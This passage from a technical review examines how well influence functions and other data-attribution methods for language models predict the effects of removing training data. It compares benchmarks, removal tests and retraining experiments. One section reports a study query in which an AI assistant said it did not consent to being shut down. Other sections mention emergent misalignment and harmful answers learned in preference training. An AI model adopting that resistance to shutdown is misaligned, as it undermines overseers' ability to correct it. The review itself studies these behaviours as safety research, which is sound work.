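Li and colleagues first argue that the curvature matrix hardly matters. In a large fine-tuned model, the Hessian has low rank, so most directions are flat. They reason that after damping with λ, the inverse of the Hessian is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, and the score reduces to the gradient dot product. Consistent with this, DataInf and LiSSA often gave nearly the same results as the dot product.

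But low rank alone is not enough for this conclusion. With damping λ = 0.1, the true inverse in a direction with curvature 100 is about 0.01, while the identity divided by λ gives 10, a thousand times too large. Training gradients tend to lie in such high-curvature directions because the Gauss-Newton matrix consists of products of gradients. Li and colleagues illustrated their argument with simulated random matrices and did not test EK-FAC, which did much better than the gradient dot product in the experiments described below.

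Their next explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. When they computed scores at successive checkpoints, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. This fits the earlier evidence that a score from a single checkpoint goes out of date.

Finally, they argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to 91%. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved them just as far, but the rate was only 0.5%. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. Since two shifts of equal length can have very different scores, this observation is not evidence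 against the method.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns retrieval. Li and colleagues ran only one retraining test of the rankings, in which they fine-tuned new models on the top-ranked examples alone. Models trained on RepSim's selections were more accurate for emotions and grammar, and all selections did about equally well for arithmetic. This test shows which examples can teach the task by themselves, but a developer who wants to delete data needs to know what the model would learn without those examples.

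Fine-tuning on the mixture with 8% harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests to 90%. This supports the labels, because the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour. Removing any one of them may still have had a tiny effect, since 19 similar examples would have remained.

### A benchmark with invented facts

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues released a benchmark with firmer grounds for deciding which documents a method should find. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on invented facts that it could not have learned during pretraining. In one task, a new token names a function that always returns the same value, and the query asks for its output on a number that no document about the function uses. In the other, a made-up rule assigns objects to one of two queues based on a single property.

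The main comparison used 50 facts, up to 50 differently worded documents per fact, and 200 queries per dataset. Yu and colleagues trained three models on each dataset, varying only the data order, for a total of 45. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that appear among the N highest-ranked. A random ranking would score about 0.02 on the function task.

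| Method, function task | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BM25 is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It does well here because each function has a unique name.

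Redundancy explains TRAK's decline. Apart from the factor 1 − p, TRAK's scores are the coefficients that best reconstruct the query's gradient from the gradients of all the documents. If one document states the fact, it gets the whole coefficient. If 50 similar documents do, each gets about a fiftieth, which is harder to distinguish from the projection's random errors. A wider projection makes those errors smaller, and it raised recall at 50 documents from 0.07 to 0.51.

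Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document in the function task. Each distractor copies the query's wording and ends in the same answer, but concerns a different function. TRAK's recall fell to zero, and EK-FAC's fell to between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25 still scored 0.89 or more. On the routing task, which had no distractors, EK-FAC never exceeded 0.32.

Yu and colleagues also trained models on the same fact documents without any distractors. On average, these models were more accurate at every number of documents per fact, with 89–100% of answers correct compared with 78–99% for the models trained with distractors. As a group, then, the distractors were not responsible for the correct answers. This weakens the argument that these rankings are reasonable because a distractor trains the model to give the right answer after the query's wording. The comparison doesn't show the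 effect of removing only one function's distractors.

### Effects of the loss and of averaging over tokens

For most methods, simple changes to the score recovered the missing documents. Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy gradients of the training documents with log-odds gradients, which don't shrink when the model is confident. They also tried scoring each document by the sum and the average of the ten highest token scores, instead of the usual average over all tokens. The table shows recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact.

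| Gradients and token scores | EK-FAC: functions | EK-FAC: with distractors | EK-FAC: routing | Dot product: functions | Dot product: with distractors | Dot product: routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, sum | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
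| Log-odds, average | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds, sum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Averaging over tokens favours short texts. A fact document has about 240 tokens and a distractor about 12, so if both contain the same total evidence, the distractor's average is about 20 times as high. With log-odds gradients, replacing the average with the sum raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.18 to 0.99. The sum also matches removal more closely, because deleting a document deletes all of its tokens. The average would be correct only if the training loss gave every document the same total weight.

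Every row of the table uses the same fine-tuned networks, linearized at the same parameters, and every EK-FAC row uses the same curvature matrix. Linearization therefore can't explain the failures that disappear when the loss and the averaging change, even though the fine-tuning changed the models substantially. In the models that Yu and colleagues checked, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. On the routing task, even the best version of EK-FAC missed almost half of the documents, so the linearization or the curvature matrix may still be causing errors.

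The changes barely improved TRAK's recall on the function task. Dropping the factor 1 − p turns its score into a log-odds score, but recall at 50 documents stayed at 0.07 with the narrow projection and rose only from 0.51 to 0.52 with the wide one.

### Removing documents and retraining mT5

Yu and colleagues also repeated, on a dataset called FTRACE-TREX, the removal test that Park and colleagues had used for TRAK. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million short examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they ranked the training data for every fact and deleted the top-ranked examples until 11,522 were gone. This was under 1% of the data and matched the number of examples that the dataset's annotators had marked as stating one of the 50 facts. For most methods, they retrained with eight seeds and repeated the test with two smaller removals,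 for a total of about 260 training runs.

| Examples removed | Share of marked examples removed | Accuracy drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 points | 12 points |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 points | 15 points |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 28% | 46 points | 14 points |
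| Dot product, original | 8% | 7 points | 3 points |
| Dot product, log-odds, top ten tokens | 18% | 23 points | 8 points |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| All marked examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |

The log-odds gradients improved every method here, including TRAK. Selecting the top tokens made little difference, probably because these examples are short. Accuracy on unrelated types of fact changed by at most four points, so the large drops were not a general effect of having less data. But accuracy also fell on other facts of the same type, because the best rankings removed examples that teach how to answer that whole type of question.

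BM25 was nearly perfect at finding the right documents for the invented functions, but removing its selection from the mT5 data had half the effect of removing the original EK-FAC selection. The methods therefore rank in opposite orders on the two tests, and only the removal test is evidence of whether deleting data will change the model.

The experiment also suggests that Park and colleagues' figures overstate the drops in accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared each result with models retrained on all the data, which answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average. Park and colleagues compared theirs with the original model, which they counted as 100% accurate. Using that baseline for Yu and colleagues' facts would have added about 14 points to every drop. The drops of 10% and 12% that Park and colleagues reported for text search and for the texts that state the facts could therefore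 be mostly due to randomness in training.

### Compressed scores on GPT-2

GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 has become a common test case because results are public for 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the data.

In September 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* used these results to test how far one can compress EK-FAC. Storing a full GPT-2 gradient takes 162 MB per training example. The paper's method, EOGP, keeps only the main directions of the EK-FAC curvature matrix and rescales the gradient so that the inner product of two compressed gradients approximates the influence score. It then stores only the sign of each remaining number, plus one shared scale per layer component.

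Uncompressed EK-FAC had the highest LDS of the methods that can run on billion-parameter models. EOGP came close to uncompressed K-FAC with 384 KB per example, less than a four-hundredth of the size of the full gradient. With 96 KB, it beat the other compression methods, including LoGra, even when they used 16 times as much storage. The researchers also deleted between 50 and 300 top-ranked passages and retrained with five seeds. Deleting EOGP's selections raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, more than deleting those of the other compressed methods.

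For OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the paper measures only how well the compressed rankings agree with EK-FAC's. It justifies this by reporting that, across 28 configurations on GPT-2, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 with the LDS. That result supports using EK-FAC to choose between compression methods, but it doesn't show that EK-FAC is accurate for a 32-billion-parameter model, because a compressed score that agrees perfectly with EK-FAC also has the same errors.

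### Why published scores disagree

Ilyas and Engstrom reported that TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance on Gemma-2B, which seems to contradict the GPT-2 results. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) wrote an open-source library for data attribution and used it to repeat Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment on GPT-2, with 400 retrained models and 50 queries.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
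|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

EK-FAC scores well above chance on GPT-2 but far below MAGIC. Quirke and colleagues say their scores are comparable to the published ones, so careless tuning by Ilyas and Engstrom probably doesn't explain the gap on this model.

The share of data removed matters less than one might expect. Suppose that effects add up and the seed is fixed. If $s_i$ is the predicted effect of removing example $i$ and $t_i$ is the actual effect, then over random subsets of any fixed size

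$$\operatorname{corr}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{removed}} s_i,\ \sum_{i\ \text{removed}} t_i\Big)=\operatorname{corr}(s,t)$$

MAGIC's near-perfect score shows that, in this experiment, the effect of removing a group of examples is nearly the sum of their individual effects. EK-FAC's Pearson correlation of 0.295 is therefore roughly the correlation between its estimates and the true effects of single examples in that run, regardless of the share of examples removed. Quirke and colleagues present influence functions as estimates of leave-one-out effects but report no leave-one-out retraining, and this correlation is the closest their results come to such a test.

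If the seed varies between runs, a method's score depends heavily on the share of training data removed, $p$. The variance between subsets is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is 25 times as large when half the data is removed as when 1% is. Suppose the variance between seeds is 0.39 times the variance between subsets when half is removed, in line with Vary and colleagues' estimate for GPT-2. With one run per subset, a flawless method would then score 0.85 when half the data is removed and only 0.30 when 1% is. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this problem by fixing the seed.

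Fixing the seed puts baselines such as TRAK at a different disadvantage, because they are meant to estimate the average effect over runs. If the run-specific part of the effect has as much variance as the shared part, a perfect estimate of the average scores 0.71. If it has ten times as much, the score is 0.30. One could measure this by averaging MAGIC's derivatives over many seeds and checking whether EK-FAC agrees better with the average than with the derivatives from a single seed.

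SOURCE doesn't assume convergence, yet it closed less than a fifth of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC. The optimizer may account for more of the gap, because EK-FAC and SOURCE both start from the formula for plain gradient descent. Correcting that formula for AdamW roughly doubled the correlations that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on WikiText-2.

The Gemma-2B test differed from the GPT-2 test in two other ways that could have pushed the baselines down to chance. The first is that its queries were less like its training data. The GPT-2 queries were passages from the same source as the training data, whereas Gemma was trained on general instructions and queried with MMLU exam questions. Few training examples closely resemble such a question, so the scores have to rank many small effects.

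The other difference is LoRA, which writes the change to each weight matrix as a product of two small matrices. One of these normally starts at zero, so the gradient for the other is also zero at first and grows only as training proceeds. The tangent kernel can therefore differ considerably between the start and end of training. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Yu and colleagues also used it and EK-FAC still found most of the documents for the invented functions when there were few documents per fact.

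Baseline settings may also explain the Gemma result. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, changing only the width of TRAK's projection changed its recall from 0.07 to 0.51, and EK-FAC's results depend on its damping. The gap to MAGIC is probably real, though, since it also appears in *MathaMAGICal*. On models with 86 and 152 million parameters, the gradient dot product scored between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same subsets. That comparison lacks a stronger baseline, because a run of SOURCE exceeded its time limit and the researchers did not obtain usable TrackStar scores.

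### When simpler methods are enough

*DATE-LM* (2025) compares attribution methods on practical tasks: selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that don't use attribution were sometimes good enough.

The best simple baseline also depends on the task. RepSim was nearly perfect at picking a top example in Li and colleagues' tests, but its recall averaged only 0.10 on Yu and colleagues' invented functions. In Li and colleagues' data, the query and the right examples were the same kind of exercise, so similar activations helped identify those examples. Yu and colleagues deliberately phrased their queries differently from the documents. A developer can't assume that the training examples behind a harmful answer will resemble it.

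Quirke and colleagues cite a more direct test by Jaburi and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more broadly. Using attribution to filter the fine-tuning data reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. The classifier would have been a reasonable first choice in that case, since it needs no gradients.

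The largest removal test in *Bergson* used MAGIC. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them chosen to teach hazardous knowledge. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. Quirke and colleagues did not run EK-FAC or TRAK on this task, so the test doesn't show whether a linearized score would have done as well.

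### Results by setting

| Study | Model and data | Test | Result for linearized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, 8% harmful data | Retrieval of harmful examples | Top example correct for 0.1–21% of queries |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA, invented functions, 50 documents each | Retrieval, three models per dataset | Recall 0.07 for TRAK and 0.45 for EK-FAC; 1.00 for EK-FAC with log-odds and top ten tokens |
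| Yu and colleagues | mT5-small, 1.56 million examples | Top-ranked removal, eight seeds | Accuracy drop of 8 points for TRAK and 30 for EK-FAC; 40 and 46 with the changes |
| *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs* | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | LDS on 100 retrained models, halves of the data | EOGP close to K-FAC with under 1/400 of the storage |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, WikiText | LDS on 400 retrained models | 0.257 for EK-FAC, 0.184 for TrackStar |
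| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B with LoRA, instruction data | LDS with random 1% removals, fixed seed | TRAK and EK-FAC no better than chance |

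## Evidence from pretraining, where full retraining is rarely possible

A developer can repeat a fine-tuning run to check an influence score, but repeating pretraining takes far more computation. Chang and colleagues pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a public collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens. Testing a single removal would have required processing almost 320 billion tokens again, and an LDS on 100 subsets would have required 100 more runs.

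Researchers therefore use tests that need less compute. They read the documents a method ranks highest, check whether these state the fact in question, train the model a little more on them, make the model unlearn them, or retrain a much smaller model. A method can do well on all of these tests and still mispredict how the model would behave if the documents had never been in the training data.

### What the 52-billion-parameter study checked

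In 2023, Grosse and colleagues extended influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks scored before then were image models with 300 million parameters. They tested accuracy only on the 810-million-parameter model, the smallest of the four, by comparing EK-FAC scores for five queries with the PBRF, the modified problem in which the model stays close to its current outputs and parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF better than the gradient dot product did, and about as well as an older, much slower method. Grosse and colleagues didn't compare the scores with retraining, which would have taken too much computation and which they didn't expect influence functions to match.

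Most of the findings about the 52-billion-parameter model come from reading its top-ranked training sequences. One query was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew has to leave, and the second was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly.

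This is plausible, but the evidence is that the texts look relevant, and Park and colleagues' removal test on mT5 showed how misleading that can be. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, although they couldn't tell whether those scores were errors. Moreover, a larger, fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, so the scores concern what makes such a reply likely in a smaller model before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave it.

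The sizes of the scores may be more useful to a developer. A score of 1 means one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. No sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries plotted, and few exceeded 0.1, a factor of about 1.1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If these estimates are roughly right, many thousands of documents contributed to each answer, and deleting the ten highest-ranked would have changed very little.

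### Factual support in an eight-billion-parameter model

Chang and colleagues wanted a clearer test than whether a passage looks relevant. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they ranked all 365 million passages of C4. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that maps similar texts to nearby vectors.

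They evaluated the rankings in two ways. For fact retrieval, another language model judged whether each passage supported the fact, and they scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank. This score is 1 if the top passage always supports the fact, and 0.5 if the first supporting passage is always second. The tail-patch test trains the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the pretraining settings, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They averaged this change over the top ten passages.

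| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Supporting passage in top ten | Tail-patch change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product, rescaled by optimizer statistics | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that support the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect. The pattern was the same in a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where the dataset lists the supporting sentences for each fact. A training step on a listed sentence raised the fact's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. A method that retrieves supporting text perfectly may therefore still miss the most influential text.

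For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, about 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the fact. Roughly another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names in it. Such passages may make an answer like "English" or "New York" more likely whatever the question. For the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, and the model may well have predicted Addis Ababa from the first name. Other results look like errors, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was about a gaming podcast.

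Chang and colleagues also traced wrong answers, which is closer to what a safety team would do. Of 1,592 wrong answers, 28.5% had a supporting passage in the top ten, but often because the answer was also correct, as when the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the dataset expected "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information and that no single bad document caused the error.

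TrackStar found more supporting passages as models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that state the fact. It could also mean that gradients in better models are easier to match, and only a removal test could distinguish between the two explanations.

### What a tail-patch step measures

As in the symmetry test, a small step of plain gradient descent changes the query's loss in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. The tail-patch test therefore mostly checks whether a score predicts this local effect at the final checkpoint. It provides little evidence about how well the curvature matrix accounts for the rest of the training data.

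The gradient dot product's poor results in the table are therefore surprising. Scaling the gradients to length 1 improved tail-patch results, which Chang and colleagues had not expected, and they suggest that it removes noise. The optimizer may also help explain the improvement. Optimizers for large models usually limit the size of each update, so a passage with an enormous gradient doesn't produce an enormous step. The cosine between two gradients can then predict the change better than their dot product.

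The tail-patch test also adds data instead of removing it. Suppose a model learned a fact from a single document and now gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Another training step on that document can raise the probability by at most 0.01, while retraining without the document could lower it to almost zero. The test would rank this document below one that slightly improves an answer the model is still unsure about.

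In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared tail-patch results with full retraining. They trained one GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. The queries were sentences these models wrote. Their own attribution method trains one copy of the model briefly towards the query and another away from it, then ranks the training passages by how much each passage's loss differs between the two copies.

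The paper's version of the tail-patch test takes one training step on all the top-ranked passages together and measures the relative change in the query's probability, ignoring its sign. The table gives the results for 20 passages.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia model | Gutenberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| TrackStar | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| Gecko | 14.5% | 258.5% |
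| Berdoz and colleagues | 76.7% | 470.7% |

In Berdoz and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia, TrackStar barely beat random choice and BM25 did far better, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. This may be because Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar's curvature matrix that comes from the queries. Their models were also much smaller, and a small model's sentences may copy phrases from its training data, which text search finds easily. A method's tail-patch result on one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

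The paper's own method has an advantage in this test. A small gradient step on one example changes the loss on a second about as much as the same size step on the second changes the loss on the first, so the method and the test measure nearly the same effect in opposite directions.

The retraining check is more informative, but very small. For four queries on the Gutenberg model, Berdoz and colleagues deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained from scratch. Deleting the passages ranked highest by their own method raised the loss on the queries more than deleting those ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko, and they take this as support for the tail-patch test. But with four methods, the same one would come first in both tests a quarter of the time even if the tests were unrelated. They also cut the books into 256-token passages that start every 128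 tokens, so almost every token appears in two passages. Deleting one passage leaves its text in the neighbouring ones, so this is a weak test of what happens when a text is removed entirely.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to a real counterfactual in November 2026 by choosing properties they could filter out of the training data. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without any sentence that had the property. Both models started from the same initialization but saw their data in different orders. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

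Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. To test them, Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and checked whether the model assigned the higher probability to the correct one. For words such as "anymore" that need a negation, the largest model was right 86% of the time when trained on all the data and 54% when trained without the relevant sentences. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the larger models, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for every pattern except the one with "there". That pattern is easy to learn, and the filter may have missed some examples of it.

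They then scored five million training sentences with the gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC, using only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the best method's precision on the 5.6-billion-token model, meaning the share of the method's top ten sentences that had the property.

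| Property | Example | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
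| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |

A second model, trained on Wikipedia, reached at most 26% on facts. BM25 found the right sentences for reflexive pronouns every time because it could search for "himself". It tied with the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other properties.

Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts on the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling every gradient to length 1. The experiment never removed the indirectly related sentences separately, so it doesn't show whether they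 influenced the model. It also doesn't test removal based on influence scores, because the filter chose what to remove.

Comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one is harder to set up in a safety investigation, because the developer would have to write a harmless alternative to the harmful answer that differs only in the relevant respect. Scoring the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there", questions and facts, but not for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negation.

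Facts were also hard to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and sentences that mentioned just one of them unless that name was too common. On the general corpus, accuracy on 601 facts started at 18.8% and fell by only 3.7 points. On Wikipedia, accuracy on 3,221 facts started at 20.5% and fell by 3.2 points. This is probably partly because a model can often guess a fact from related ones.

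The small net drops hide much larger changes in which facts the models got right. On the general corpus, the full model got about 113 facts right, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong. Since the net loss was only about 22 facts, the filtered model must have got about 30 right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model has one fewer wrong capital to choose for the Czech Republic. But they trained with a single seed, and two models trained on the same data with different seeds would also disagree about some facts. Without measuring that disagreement, we can't tell how many of the 52 losses came from the missing sentences.

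### Unlearning parts of OLMo 3's training data

*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averaged attribution scores over large parts of a corpus because single-document scores can be too noisy to interpret. The study used OLMo3-7B, an open model from Ai2 whose pretraining data contains 1.26 billion unique documents. Classifiers sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 regions, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar for four multiple-choice tests. They took the documents' gradients from the pretrained model and the queries' gradients from its instruction-tuned version. The project used about 37,000 GPU-hours.

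The influence profile of SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other test. Text about literature and social life had a positive influence on SocialIQA, whereas performance on the other tests, which covered science reasoning and knowledge of science and social science, depended more on documentation.

Averaging did not remove the sensitivity to outliers. Each profile is standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the squares of its 576 scores add up to about 576. One region, literature in the format of customer support, scores 16.0 for SocialIQA and contributes 256 of that total. It scores −7.3 and −5.8 for the two knowledge tests. If SocialIQA's correlation with each of these tests was 0.22, leaving out this region would raise both correlations to between 0.5 and 0.6. Customer support about literature is also an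 unusual category, and if it contains few real examples, its average could be noisy.

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning. They trained a small set of added weights to raise the model's loss on chosen documents while preserving its general ability. Then they compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from unlearning random documents on the same topic.

| Test | Effect of unlearning top-ranked documents, compared with random ones |
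|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Clearly larger drop in accuracy |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | Weak evidence of a larger drop |
| MMLU Social Sciences | No significant difference |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | Slightly smaller drop |

According to the project's website, *Capabilibara*, the median difference on SocialIQA was 1.6 accuracy points, even though the random sets were five times as large as the 200 top-ranked documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes only this positive result, but it was the one clear success in four tests, so the full results provide much weaker support for the method.

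The comparison also doesn't test the main claim, that literature matters more for social reasoning than, say, software does. Both sets of documents come from the same topic, so a larger drop shows only that the ranking within a topic contains useful information. The check therefore depends on the single-document scores that Matlin and colleagues considered too noisy to interpret.

Unlearning can also have a much larger effect than removal. In the ten-copies model from the earlier section, retraining without one copy lowers θ only from 0.91 to 0.90, because the other nine copies keep it high. Unlearning that copy means raising its loss, which requires lowering θ, and the developer can keep lowering it to 0.5 or even 0. All ten copies depend on θ, so the model also loses what it learned from the other nine. Documents in a language model share parameters too, but in less obvious ways.

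*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence of such damage to neighbouring knowledge, and of the opposite problem, in which suppressed behaviour returns after training on independent facts. In that case, unlearning may have hidden the behaviour without removing what the model had learned. A developer could use unlearning to choose which removals to test by retraining, but the size of the drop after unlearning is not an estimate of the effect of retraining.

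### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Another substitute is to retrain a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large language models in the same way. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from automatic data selection. They then checked whether datasets that gave a small model a low loss on a test also did so for the largest model.

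Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest models, gave losses that correlated highly with those of the largest models. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computation, did noticeably worse on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions with short factual answers. Correlations on individual questions were also weaker for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

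On some tests, the small models' losses were informative even when their answers were no better than random guesses. This is encouraging for safety work. A small model may never produce the harmful behaviour that a developer is investigating, but the developer could still measure how the data affects the model's loss on a harmful answer.

But replacing an entire dataset is a much larger change than removing a few documents. Suppose a large model's loss varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.6, and predictions from a small model have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between predicted and actual loss is then above 0.99. If the developer compares removals whose effects vary by only 0.01, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to about 0.2. The errors may shrink for smaller changes, but the experiment with ten datasets can't show whether they do.

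Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on small networks and used them to predict the outputs of large networks retrained on random subsets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. A small network's scores were almost as good as the large network's own, but neither predicted the retrained networks' outputs well. Khaddaj and colleagues put the low values down to the attribution method and training randomness, and note that a more accurate method might transfer less well between sizes.

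Findings about language models also give reasons for caution about using a small model to choose which documents to remove from a larger model's training data. Grosse and colleagues found that the top-ranked sequches changed from shared words to shared themes as models grew, and TrackStar found more supporting passages for larger models. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on reflexive pronouns, K-FAC found more of the right sentences for smaller training runs than for larger ones. These findings don't directly contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, since two models can respond similarly to whole datasets and still learn a behaviour from different documents. But a developer choosing documents this way needs both models to have learned the behaviour from the same ones, and nobody in these studies measured that by retraining language models.

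A small model is more useful for choosing a whole training set. Khaddaj and colleagues used scores from models with as few as 125 million parameters to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data gave better results than random data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The benefit started to shrink only when the small model used about a quarter of the large model's compute or less.

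### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

During preference training, OLMo learned to give harmful answers that may draw on knowledge from pretraining. A developer might therefore ask which pretraining documents made these answers possible. A single-stage influence function computes all gradients on the fine-tuned model, as if the pretraining documents had been part of the last stage of training.

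Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, separate the two stages. For a pretraining document z, their score is

$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where "pt" refers to the pretrained model and "ft" to the fine-tuned one. From right to left, the first two factors estimate how the document shifted the pretrained parameters. The next factor estimates how much of this shift survives fine-tuning, and the last one converts the rest into a change in the query.

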